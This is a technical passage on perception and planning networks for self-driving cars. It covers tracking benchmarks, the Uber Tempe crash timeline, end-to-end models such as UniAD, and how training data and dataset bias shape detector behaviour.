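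Rankings also depend on the videos. MOT17 shows pedestrians in crowded places, while DanceTrack shows groups of dancers who look alike and often change direction. Zeng and colleagues compared MOTR with ByteTrack, a modular tracker that first matches high-confidence boxes to tracks, then tries to match the remaining tracks to low-confidence boxes. ByteTrack scored higher on MOT17 (63.1 HOTA to 57.8), but MOTR scored higher on DanceTrack (54.2 to 47.7). Adžemović (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, found the same pattern among later systems, with hand-written association doing best in dense scenes with steady motion and learned association doing best where motion was complex.

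The DanceTrack scores show where the progress has come from:

| Tracker | Year | HOTA | DetA | AssA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 2021 | 47.7 | 71.0 | 32.1 |
| MOTR | 2021 | 54.2 | 73.5 | 40.2 |
| PlugTrack | 2026 | 63.3 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| TBDQ-Net | 2026 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 59.8 |
| Identity painting | 2026 | 40.3 | 37.6 | 44.1 |

The figures for TBDQ-Net and the modular tracker PlugTrack come from *TAQ-MOTR* (2026), which introduced an end-to-end tracker in November. This tracker beats MOTRv2 by 2.1 points of HOTA and 4.1 of AssA, with slightly lower detection accuracy, and works without MOTRv2's separate detector or extra training images. The last row comes from *The generator is the tracker* (2026), which uses an image generator to paint each person in a colour that stays the same across frames. This method has no detector and misses many dancers, but it keeps identities better than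 MOTR did.

Modular trackers have improved too. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026) tested several association rules and found that two-stage matching, the kind ByteTrack uses, worked best on every benchmark. It reached 69.4 HOTA on MOT17, 68.6 on the denser MOT20 and 63.3 on DanceTrack. Learned association still seems to be better for tracking dancers, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. *Beyond the Survey* (2026) argues that a fair comparison would give all trackers the same detections, and notes that most leading systems still use the Kalman filter.

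None of these benchmarks covers driving. On the BDD100K driving videos, MOTR made 3,493 identity switches, compared with 8,315 for an earlier baseline, but scored slightly lower on consistent identity (43.5 against 44.5). Traffic mostly moves more steadily than dancers, which favours written rules, but the camera also moves and vehicles often block the view of people.

### Objects that vanish behind others

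A car's planner must still account for a pedestrian hidden by a van, yet most driving networks learn to drop hidden pedestrians from their output. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the labels. In nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, about 30 per cent of the road users present at any moment return no lidar or radar signal. The standard procedure removes them from both training and scoring, so a network that keeps reporting a hidden pedestrian is penalised for a false alarm.

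Papais and colleagues filled in the missing positions, mostly by interpolating between the last sighting and the next, which raised the number of labelled boxes from 932,000 to 1.33 million. Their network, BeyondSight, updates each object's query in three steps. The first moves the query forward in time without using the new images. The second searches the images for evidence. The third keeps whichever version has the higher confidence and refines it. The network also outputs whether the object is observable, so an engineer can tell a pedestrian the car currently detects from one whose presence is only assumed.

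Average precision for hidden objects rose from 0 to 0.249, where 1 is perfect. The initial 0 is expected because the earlier network was not trained to report hidden objects. The planned path's average error relative to the recorded drive fell from 0.61 to 0.54 metres. These results cover only hidden objects that move fairly smoothly. Papais and colleagues exclude sudden manoeuvres that the surrounding frames would not reveal, such as a child turning behind a parked van and running into the road.

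### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the events from the car's data. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the agency's report, is still one of the most detailed public accounts of a tracking failure.

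The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software combined their data to classify objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other". It then predicted each object's path from the object's track so far and its usual goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

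One further rule proved important. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
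| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; collision imminent |

The system detected the woman when she was about 110 metres away and tracked her until the impact, but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time her label changed, the software lost the history showing that she was moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software combined that history with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her as a stationary object. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

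By then it was too late to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 40 to stop within the system's braking limits. At 2.5 seconds, it still had about 48 metres and needed about 42, so a correct prediction then could have prevented the collision.

The software did not brake hard even when it detected the emergency. To avoid reacting to false alarms, its designers had added a one-second delay in which the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system was to sound an alarm and slow down gradually. It did so 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only afterwards. Uber's system had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, the Volvo system avoided the collision in 17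 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The software rule was one of several factors in the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme, and the car's inward-facing camera showed her looking down from about six seconds before the crash until one second before it. The agency listed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and supervision of operators, among the contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

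The crash is an argument against designing trackers with hand-written connections between stages. Three types of sensor were working with no reported faults, but the system lost the information it needed because an engineer had made the use of an object's history depend on its label. The system might still have had a high HOTA score, since it kept tracking the woman and the failure came in the next stage, which did not use her past positions. In a network with track queries, the label is only one output of the query, and a change of label does not by itself erase what the query has stored.

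The same crash is an argument for readable stages. Because the system recorded labels, tracks and predicted paths separately, investigators could find each point where it lost the object's history and identify the rule responsible. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. A track query might have followed the woman correctly, but if it had failed, there would have been no such rule for investigators to find or Uber to rewrite. Even the Tempe timeline, however, shows only when the label changed, not what in the sensor data made the classifier switch between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

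## Training the parts as one network

In the Tempe crash, a hand-written rule between two stages discarded the woman's earlier positions. Engineers can avoid such rules by training the stages together, so that training determines what each stage passes to the next. Researchers first gave several tasks a shared backbone, then combined the images from all the cameras into one map of the ground, and later added tracking, forecasting and path planning to the same network. These changes saved computation and preserved information that would otherwise have been lost between stages, but they made the parts depend more on one another.

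### One backbone, several heads

Networks for detection, segmentation and depth all start by computing feature maps, so a car that runs them separately repeats much of the work. *MultiNet* (Teichmann, Weber and colleagues, 2016) computes the maps only once. Its backbone turns a street image of 1,248 × 384 pixels into a grid of 39 × 12 positions with 512 values each. One head uses this grid to draw boxes around vehicles, another to mark the road surface, and a third to classify the type of street.

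The three tasks took 37.3, 42.1 and 37.8 milliseconds when run separately with the fastest backbone, or 117 in total. The joint network did all three in 42.5 milliseconds. The effect on accuracy was mixed. The score for marking the road hardly changed. The score for vehicles that are hard to detect rose from 68.2 to 72.1 with the fastest backbone, but fell by about two points with each of two larger ones. Street classification became slightly less accurate with all three backbones.

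A network with several heads has several losses, which designers combine in a weighted sum:

$$L = \sum_i \lambda_i L_i .$$

MultiNet sets every task weight $\lambda_i$ to 1. The choice matters because training on each task adjusts the same backbone. Suppose that, for one backbone weight, the gradient of the detection loss is 3 and the gradient of the segmentation loss is −2. With equal task weights, the sum is 1, so training lowers the backbone weight, which helps detection and harms segmentation. Doubling the task weight for segmentation makes the sum 3 − 4 = −1, so training raises the backbone weight instead.

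Sharing a network between tasks can make it perform worse on one of them than if that task were trained alone, which researchers call negative transfer. Sharing can also help. Liang, Yang and colleagues found in *Multi-Task Multi-Sensor Fusion for 3D Object Detection* that their network detected objects better when it also learned to estimate the ground surface and fill in sparse depth measurements.

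Finding good task weights by trial and error requires many training runs. In 2018 Alex Kendall, Yarin Gal and Roberto Cipolla proposed learning them along with everything else. For tasks that predict quantities such as distances, their loss is

$$L = \sum_i \left( \frac{L_i}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i \right),$$

where training adjusts each $\sigma_i$. A larger $\sigma_i$ reduces the influence of task $i$, and the logarithm keeps it from growing without limit. For a given $L_i$, the total is lowest when $\sigma_i^2 = L_i$. A task with a loss of 4 therefore gets a weight of 1/8, and one with a loss of 0.25 gets a weight of 2. This stops a task from dominating just because its errors are in large units. However, a loss can also be high because the task is difficult, and the formula then reduces the influence of a task that may matter a great deal for safety.

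### From camera images to a map of the ground

A car with six cameras has six sets of feature maps, and a lorry beside the car may appear partly in two of them. The planner needs one position for that lorry, in metres. Most current designs therefore transfer the image features to a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of the ground around the car.

The transfer relies on the geometry of the camera. On flat ground, a point's distance $Z$ fixes its row in the image, by the same formula that gives a car's distance from the position of its tyres. If the point lies $X$ metres to the right, its column is

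$$u = u_0 + \frac{fX}{Z},$$

where $u_0$ is the middle column and $f$ the focal length. With $f$ = 720 pixels, a point 19.8 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right lies 73 pixels to the right of the middle.

BEVFormer, a widely used method from 2022, starts from the map and gives each cell a query. The program calculates where points at several heights above the ground in that cell would appear in each camera image. The query then uses attention to gather features from around those points, as well as information from the previous map.

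Jonah Philion and Sanja Fidler's *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) starts from the images. For each position in a camera's feature map, the network estimates the probability of each of many distances, then spreads the features along the line of sight in those proportions. If it gives a probability of 0.7 to 20 metres and 0.3 to 24 metres, the cell at 20 metres receives the features multiplied by 0.7 and the cell at 24 metres receives them multiplied by 0.3.

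Both methods require each camera's exact mounting position and angle. If the car's nose dips, BEVFormer's calculation can point to ground a few metres from the right place, although the attention layers may learn to compensate partly during training. The error then affects every head that uses the map.

### Detection, tracking and forecasting in one pass

In *Fast and Furious*, Luo, Yang and Urtasun (2020) describe a single network, first presented in 2018, that detects vehicles, tracks them and forecasts their movement. They worked for the Uber division that ran the Tempe car, but that car's software kept these steps separate. Their network uses lidar, which measures positions in three dimensions, so it needs no projection from images. The program divides an area of 144 × 80 metres into cells 20 centimetres wide and marks each one as occupied or empty at 29 heights. It stacks five successive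 scans after correcting for the movement of the car carrying the lidar. The points on a parked car then line up, while those on a moving car leave a trail from which the network can learn to estimate speed.

At each position, the network outputs the probability of a vehicle, a box for the present and boxes for several future frames. The loss is

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{class}} + \sum_{i=t}^{t+n} L_{\text{box}}^{(i)},$$

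where $t$ is the current frame, $n$ the number of future frames and $\alpha$ the task weight for classification. Tracking then needs no separate matching algorithm. If a new box overlaps one that the network predicted earlier for the same moment, the program treats them as the same vehicle and averages them. When a lorry briefly hides a car, the earlier predictions still provide a box.

Luo and colleagues trained and tested the network on Uber's own recordings. They added its features one at a time, which shows where the improvement came from:

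| Version | Detection score (mAP at an IoU of 0.7) |
|---|---|
| One scan | 77.2 |
| Five scans, merged gradually | 82.3 |
| The same, also trained to forecast | 81.6 |
| The same, with past forecasts averaged in | 83.1 |

Most of the gain in detection came from using more scans. The detection score fell slightly when the network was also trained to forecast, and detection benefited only once the program used the forecasts. Tracking benefited more clearly. With the same detections, the network reached a MOTA of 80.9, compared with 73.1 for Hungarian matching. Its forecasts for ten frames ahead were off by less than 0.33 metres on average, but this figure covers only vehicles it had detected. Luo and colleagues did not test the network on pedestrians.

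*PnPNet* (2020) later added a tracking module whose longer histories feed the forecasts, while keeping a single backbone. In *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* (2022), Peri, Luiten and colleagues instead trained a network to detect objects' future positions and then trace each one back to the object's current position. Several future positions can lead back to one car, so the network can represent a driver who may either turn or go straight.

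### UniAD: from cameras to a planned path

The car's own path was still missing from these networks. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-oriented Autonomous Driving*, argued that designers should choose and arrange all the other tasks to serve planning. Their network, UniAD, works in six steps:

1. A backbone and BEVFormer turn the camera images into a bird's-eye-view map.
2. Track queries find road users in this map and follow them over time. An extra query represents the car itself.
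3. Map queries outline lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area.
4. A forecasting module lets the track queries exchange information with one another and with the map queries, then outputs several possible paths for each road user.
5. An occupancy module predicts which cells of the ground each road user will cover.
6. The planner combines the car's own query with a command such as "turn left" and outputs a path.

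The modules pass each other queries rather than boxes. Engineers can convert a track query into a box to see what the network has found, but the forecasting module uses the whole query. Hu and colleagues first trained tracking and mapping for 6 passes through the data, then trained everything together for another 20, because this made training more stable.

One step after the planner is still hand-written. When UniAD is in use, a numerical procedure adjusts the planned path $\hat\tau$ by minimising

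$$\lambda_{\text{coord}} \lVert \tau - \hat\tau \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{obs}} \sum_t D(\tau_t, O_t),$$

where $\tau$ is the adjusted path and $D$ is a penalty that grows as the path approaches cells that the occupancy module expects to be full at time $t$. An engineer can read and change this rule, as with the threshold in non-maximum suppression.

In the final version of *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues trained UniAD on nuScenes with different combinations of tasks to find out which tasks help which others. The forecast error below is the average distance between a road user's real path and the closest predicted path. The path error is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

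| Tasks trained together | Forecast error (m) | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting only | 0.815 | – | – |
| Tracking, forecasting | 0.751 | – | – |
| Tracking, mapping, forecasting | 0.736 | – | – |
| Tracking, mapping, forecasting, occupancy | 0.710 | – | – |
| Planning only | – | 1.131 | 0.773 |
| All except occupancy | 0.741 | 1.014 | 0.717 |
| All five | 0.728 | 1.004 | 0.430 |
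| All five, as separate heads | 0.858 | 1.154 | 0.941 |

Tracking helped forecasting most, and mapping added little. Adding the occupancy forecast reduced collisions by 40 per cent but hardly changed the path error. Part of that reduction probably comes from the hand-written adjustment, which needs the occupancy forecast. In a separate test, the adjustment lowered the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39 to 1.05 per cent but moved the path slightly further from the human driver's.

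The last row shows clear negative transfer. Forecasting and planning were both worse with five separate heads on a shared backbone than when trained alone. UniAD's advantage therefore came from the connections between its modules.

Training with planning did little to improve perception. The tracking score was 0.348 for tracking alone and 0.358 in the full network, while the lane score fell from 0.305 to 0.302. UniAD also tracked less well than a conventional tracker with separate matching, which scored 0.378. Adding the planner made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the error from 0.710 to 0.728 metres.

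All these figures come from recorded drives, in which the car never follows the planned path. The tests therefore leave out how a planning mistake would change what the cameras record next. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) calls the gap between such tests and realistic driving one of the field's most pressing problems.

### Why inner values lose their meaning

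An engineer might expect that somewhere inside a network trained only on the final path there is a number for the distance to the van ahead. Training does not guarantee this, and a network with just two weights shows why. The input $x$ is 1. The first part computes a "distance" $d = w \cdot x$, and the second computes a planned speed $p = v \cdot d$. The true distance is 10 metres and the correct speed is 10 kilometres per hour. If only the speed has a loss, that loss is

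$$L = (p - 10)^2 = (v \cdot w \cdot x - 10)^2 .$$

The loss is zero for $w = 10$ and $v = 1$, for $w = 5$ and $v = 2$, and for any other pair whose product is 10. The car drives at the same speed with each of these pairs, but $d$ is 10 with the first, which happens to be the distance in metres, and 5 with the second, which is not. The random starting weights determine which pair training finds.

Giving the distance its own loss removes this freedom:

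$$L = (p - 10)^2 + \lambda (d - 10)^2 .$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the pair (5, 2) now has a loss of 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, and only (10, 1) has a loss of zero. An engineer can then read $d$ as a distance in metres, at least for inputs like those in the training set.

Real networks have far more freedom. If one layer computes a list of values $d = Wx$ and the next computes $p = Vd$, then for any invertible matrix $M$

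$$V(Wx) = (VM^{-1})(MWx).$$

Replacing the layers $W$ and $V$ with $MW$ and $VM^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged but makes each inner value a mixture of the old ones. Zeroing negative values between the layers restricts the possible mixtures, but training can still reorder the inner values and rescale each by any positive factor.

The example also shows why engineers cannot exchange parts between two such networks. Combining the first part of one ($w = 10$) with the second part of the other ($v = 2$) gives a speed of 20, twice the correct value, although both original networks were perfect. Adding a converter that halves $d$ would correct the speed.

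### The case for joint training, and a test of it

Supporters of joint training point out that an interface between separate stages always discards some information. If a detector passes on only boxes with a confidence above 0.5, the later stages receive nothing about a half-hidden pedestrian who scores 0.45. A box also doesn't record that a cyclist is looking over her shoulder, which would help predict a turn. A query can encode both a detection's low confidence and the direction in which a cyclist is looking.

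Joint training can also adjust an early part of the network in response to an error in a later part. If the planned path passes too close to a pedestrian, the gradient reaches the layers that estimated the pedestrian's position. Wan, Keen and Vinel (2026), in *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction*, expect joint learning to suppress errors that would otherwise build up from stage to stage, but they keep the road map as a separate module in their own design so that users can replace it.

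These advantages are plausible, but a fair test has to give joint and separate systems the same information. Most forecasting research had used tracks that people had checked and corrected, which made separate forecasters look much better than they would in a car. In *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) gave UniAD's detections and tracks to a separate forecaster, LaPred, then compared LaPred's forecasts with UniAD's own.

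They took their main score, forecasting average precision, from Peri and colleagues, who had shown that simple programs could exploit the usual measures. A forecast counts as correct if the object's detected present position is within 2 metres of the true one and the best predicted end point is within 4 metres. The score also penalises missed and invented objects, whereas the usual distance errors cover only objects that the detector found.

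| Forecaster, with five possible paths | Tracks from | Forecasting AP | Average error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaPred | human labels | 0.588 | 1.55 |
| LaPred | UniAD | 0.123 | 2.68 |
| UniAD | UniAD | 0.094 | 2.07 |

LaPred beat UniAD on the main score without training on imperfect tracks, though UniAD's paths were closer to the real ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that joint forecasting was not yet better than conventional forecasting. But the comparison slightly favours LaPred, which normally uses a hand-checked road map, while UniAD builds its map from camera images. LaPred depends heavily on the map, and its score with perfect tracks fell from 0.760 to 0.460 when Xu and colleagues retrained it without one. UniAD's score barely changed when they removed its map and retrained it (0.117 to 0.118), consistent with the small effect of mapping in UniAD's own tests.

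The much larger drop, from 0.588 to 0.123, came from errors in perception. Xu and colleagues tried to reduce it by training LaPred further on UniAD's tracks. The average error fell from 2.14 to 1.61 metres, but forecasting AP rose only from 0.180 to 0.198. A forecaster can learn to correct a badly placed car, but it can't forecast one missing from its input. In further tests, position errors worsened the forecasts most, and swapped identities had a smaller effect. Those tests covered only cars, trucks and buses, and one can infer little from such averages about a rare case like the Tempe crash.

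*Towards Streaming Perception* (2020), a study of forecasting under time pressure, also found no immediate advantage for joint training. It compared a joint network that forecasts future feature maps with a fast detector followed by a Kalman filter. The joint network was so slow that its forecasts arrived too late to help, and it did not outperform the detector and filter even when the researchers treated it as fast.

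The evidence up to 2023 therefore supports connecting the modules rather than putting separate heads on one backbone, but nobody had shown that a jointly trained network forecasts better than a good separate forecaster given the same detections. UniAD scored better on distance but worse on forecasting AP, so the comparison also depends on the choice of score.

### What coupling costs

When the planner receives boxes measured in metres, engineers can replace the detector and keep the planner, provided the new detector makes similar errors. If it receives learned values instead, the same values may mean something different with a new detector. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this problem is.

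Li and colleagues trained the same perception network twice on the same simulated drives, with different random starting weights. Both versions learned to draw a segmented map of the ground about equally well, with mean IoUs of 0.593 and 0.586. The researchers then connected the second version to the planner trained with the first. The driving score, which combines the completed share of the route with penalties for collisions and other violations, fell from 98.6 to 34.9 out of 100. When they connected the second version to the layers that draw the first version's map, the mean IoU fell to 0.203.

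This is the same problem as in the two-weight example, but in a real network. The map had its own loss in both versions, which made it readable and accurate. But the planner used the values from which the network computes the map, and nothing held those values fixed. A standard accuracy test of the new perception network would have found almost nothing wrong.

Li and colleagues also tested a remedy that works like the converter in the example. They left both networks unchanged and inserted a small layer, a "stitcher", that translates the new values into the old ones. The linear version is a matrix fitted to 2,048 pairs of examples, while the convolutional version is trained on labelled images.

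| Change to perception | Driving score, no repair | Planner retrained | Linear stitcher | Convolutional stitcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random starting weights | 34.9 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| Different sensor arrangement | 15.3 | 97.6 | 43.8 | 91.2 |
| Trained on real streets, used in simulator | 34.8 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 89.9 |

With new starting weights, the two sets of inner values differed mostly by a linear mixture, as in the equation with the matrix $M$. A changed sensor arrangement needed more than a linear mixture, and there retraining the planner took 22 hours, while fitting the convolutional stitcher took less than one hour.

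The result in the last row is harder to interpret because the convolutional stitcher learned from labelled simulator images, so it may also have helped the perception network handle an environment it was not trained on. All the driving tests used one manoeuvre, a right turn into dense traffic without traffic lights, and one type of planner. Li and colleagues describe that type as particularly sensitive to such changes, so other planners may be less affected. Even so, a manufacturer who updates the perception part of a coupled system should retest the driving as well as the perception.

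Coupling also makes faults harder to locate. Hu and colleagues report cases in which UniAD planned a reasonable path although its tracker had missed an object. The planner also draws directly on the bird's-eye-view map, so it may have used information about the object that the tracker did not turn into a box. This is good for safety, but it means that one cannot tell from the boxes alone what information the planner had or used. The Tempe investigators, by contrast, could read the rules that produced the predicted path.

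### What designers still keep readable

Companies describe their systems in general terms, so the systems are hard to place in this scheme. In 2022 Hu and colleagues cited Tesla as an example of several heads on a shared backbone. They cited Mobileye and Nvidia, two suppliers of driving systems, as examples of both shared backbones and separate models.

In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, described a single network, trained end to end, that turns camera images and other inputs into driving commands. He said it can also produce readable outputs, such as a 3D reconstruction of the scene. Two months later, Waymo described a system whose parts exchange learned values and can train together end to end. This system also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in explicit form, which Waymo uses to check the system's behaviour on the road, evaluate it and run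 simulations. An outsider can't tell from such descriptions how much the driving depends on these readable outputs.

Intermediate tasks can also improve the driving itself, which gives designers a further reason to keep them. In *SUV*, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing video-generating network to continue the view from a car's front camera for four seconds. It produces four versions of the future, showing the ordinary picture, the classes of things, their relative depth and their tracks. A separate planning network uses the inner values of all four. The researchers, some of whom work for the Chinese supplier Yinwang, varied both the training tasks and what the planner could use. The score below, out of 100, covers safety, progress and comfort on a set of difficult scenes.

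| Training tasks | Planner cannot use the predicted future | Planner can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video only | 30.5 | 35.0 |
| Video, classes, depth and tracks | 32.8 | 36.9 |

Learning the extra tasks helped even when the planner had no access to their predictions, presumably because it still used features of the current scene that those tasks had shaped. Of the three added outputs, removing access to the tracks lowered the score most, from 36.9 to 35.4. On ordinary scenes the differences were much smaller, with all four versions scoring between 89.7 and 91.0.

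The planner does not need the readable videos, because it uses the inner values before the network turns them into pictures. Yuan and colleagues produce the pictures only to evaluate or display the predictions. For an engineer to have a record of the predictions after a crash, the car would have to save the inner values or generate the videos while driving. Speed is also a constraint, since the best-scoring setting takes 1.36 seconds to compute each plan on a powerful desktop graphics card. A faster setting takes 0.29 seconds and still scores 36.1.

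SAM 3 supplied the masks and tracks, and Depth Anything 3 supplied the depths. Nobody labelled these or the classes by hand. Yuan and colleagues also used the two models to score the predictions, so the scores measure agreement with the models rather than accuracy about the actual scene. If SAM 3 regularly misses a certain kind of road user, the test will count the new network as correct when it also misses it.

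## How the training set determines behaviour

A network can learn SAM 3's mistakes from its training set, but its behaviour also depends on where the camera car drove, which objects were labelled and how the images were altered. These effects are strong, although two networks with the same training set can still behave differently.

### Why rare cases count for little

Training lowers the average loss over all the training examples. If group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of the examples and has an average loss of $L_g$, then

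$$L = \sum_g s_g L_g .$$

Test scores average in much the same way. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1 per cent of the pedestrians in a test set, and a detector finds 40 per cent of them and 95 per cent of everyone else. Its overall recall is 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 40 = 94.45 per cent. Raising recall for wheelchair users to 95 per cent would add only 0.55 points, the same gain as raising recall for everyone else from 95 to about 95.6 per cent.

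The loss gives rare cases somewhat more influence than the score does, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the rare group makes up 1 per cent of the examples, and the average loss is 1.5 for that group and 0.05 for common pedestrians, the rare group contributes 0.015 of a total of 0.0645, or 23 per cent. A large network will therefore usually fit its rare training examples eventually, but with only a few dozen of them it can do so by memorising details of those pictures, which won't help it find wheelchair users in new pictures. Designers can give a rare group more weight, as U-Net does for the gaps between cells, but only if the labels identify the group.

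Averaging also explains why networks learn shortcuts, cues that predict the right answer in the training set but fail elsewhere. Suppose 95 per cent of the cows in a training set stand on grass, compared with 20 per cent of the other animals, and an animal's shape alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that it is a cow. If the two cues are independent, grass multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, which raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.98. A background without grass multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.0625, which lowers the probability to 0.36. On pictures like those in the training set, a network that uses the grass is more accurate than one that ignores it, so training favours the shortcut.

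In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a commercial recognition service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included no animal.

Shortcuts can also be invisible to people. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a test by Model and Shamir, who cut a small, apparently blank piece of background from each image in several standard collections. If a classifier can still identify the object from this piece more often than chance, the collection must contain some other clue, such as the lighting used for each class.

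### From the camera car to the weights

A detector learns to ignore anything that isn't on its list of classes, because training treats it as background and penalises the network for drawing a box around it. Labelling rules matter for borderline cases, such as whether a woman pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, a cyclist or two separate objects. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, note that annotators usually receive detailed instructions with examples of such cases, but that few datasets are released with these instructions. Without them, an inspector can't tell whether an odd output is a mistake or follows a rule that the network learned correctly.

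Label errors have a more exact effect. Suppose annotators overlook a share $1 - q$ of the pedestrians who look a certain way, and the network cannot tell from the image which ones they overlooked. The average loss for its predicted probability $p$ is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. If the annotators missed 10 per cent of people in dark clothes at night, the best the network can do on this loss is to report such people with a confidence of 0.9. If they missed 60 per cent, the confidence falls to 0.4, and a car that ignores boxes below 0.5 will ignore these people. Errors spread evenly over all pedestrians lower every score a little, while errors concentrated on one group can make that group disappear.

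Robicheaux and colleagues trained detectors on datasets with ten labelled examples per class, whose images could also contain unlabelled objects. Ordinary training counts those objects as background. When the team changed the loss so that, in each image, only fully labelled classes could count as background, average precision rose from 20.7 to 23.4 for the small YOLOv8 and from 21.1 to 23.1 for the medium one.

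The camera's position also affects the result, since the depth networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested estimated distance mainly from how high an object stood in the image. Designers also add altered copies of the images to the training set, a practice called augmentation. Each kind of alteration trains the network to ignore a difference. Mirrored copies, for example, train it to treat left and right as interchangeable, which is correct for pedestrians but wrong for arrows on road signs.

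### Every collection has its own signature

In 2011 Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which dataset a photograph came from. It used hand-designed features such as HOG, as *What Are We Really Measuring* (2026) recounts, and was right far more often than chance. They also found that a model trained on one dataset did poorly on others.

Researchers responded by building much larger and more varied image collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test on three of them: YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain images from the wider web. They trained a convolutional network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 new images from each. It identified the collection each image came from 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. A network with only 7,000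 weights still reached 72.4 per cent.

As a control, Liu and He split a single collection at random into several pretend collections. The network could tell these apart only by memorising individual images, and it failed once there were many images. The real collections must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new images.

Liu and He also tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six. Accuracy was above 80 per cent for sixteen of these combinations and between 63 and 72 per cent for the four that include both DataComp and LAION, which were drawn from the same archive of web pages. Much of the signature therefore seems to come from the source of the images.

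Researchers have since applied the test to licence plates and brain scans, among other things. The test does not show whether a difference between collections matters for any practical task. A network might recognise a collection by its subjects or image processing and still find pedestrians equally well in every collection.

### Animals and streets in new places

Camera traps, which photograph any animal that sets them off, allow a cleaner test because each one stays in the same place and no photographer chooses the view. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained networks on pictures taken at ten locations on even days, then tested them on pictures from the same locations on odd days and from nine new locations.

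| Test | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error, whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Classification error, animal cut out | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Detection, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 | 77.1 | 70.2 |

Cropping each image to the animal removes most of the background and more than halves the errors, but the error rate at new locations is still more than double that at familiar ones. Differences in lighting, viewing angle and type of camera may explain the gap. The overall mix of species was similar in both tests, so it is probably not the cause.

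Doubling the number of training images from the same places raised accuracy at new locations only from 83.0 to 83.4 per cent. The network needed about 20 times as many training examples of a species to reach the same error rate at new locations as at familiar ones. This suggests that a carmaker may gain less from another thousand hours on the same roads than from a few hours on new ones.

Detectors' performance dropped less than classifiers', and the drop almost disappeared when Beery and colleagues took the most confident detection from each short burst of pictures (84.8 against 84.1). A car's cameras also get several chances to detect a pedestrian, but the car may have little time to wait for a better view.

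Driving benchmarks often test networks on places that also appear in the training set. The dataset nuScenes covers only about 5 square kilometres of Boston and Singapore, and the recording cars drove the same streets many times. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that 79 per cent of nuScenes validation samples and 86 per cent of test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. For Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities, the figures are 45 and 42 per cent.

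This matters most for online mapping, in which a network draws the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around the car from its current sensor data. If it has seen the street in training, it can recognise the buildings and reproduce the map from memory. The study therefore divided both datasets again so that training and test streets did not overlap, and retrained the leading networks. These are the scores of MapTRv2, averaged over three limits (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) on how far a predicted line may lie from the true one:

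| Test streets | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original division | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| New streets in the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| New cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

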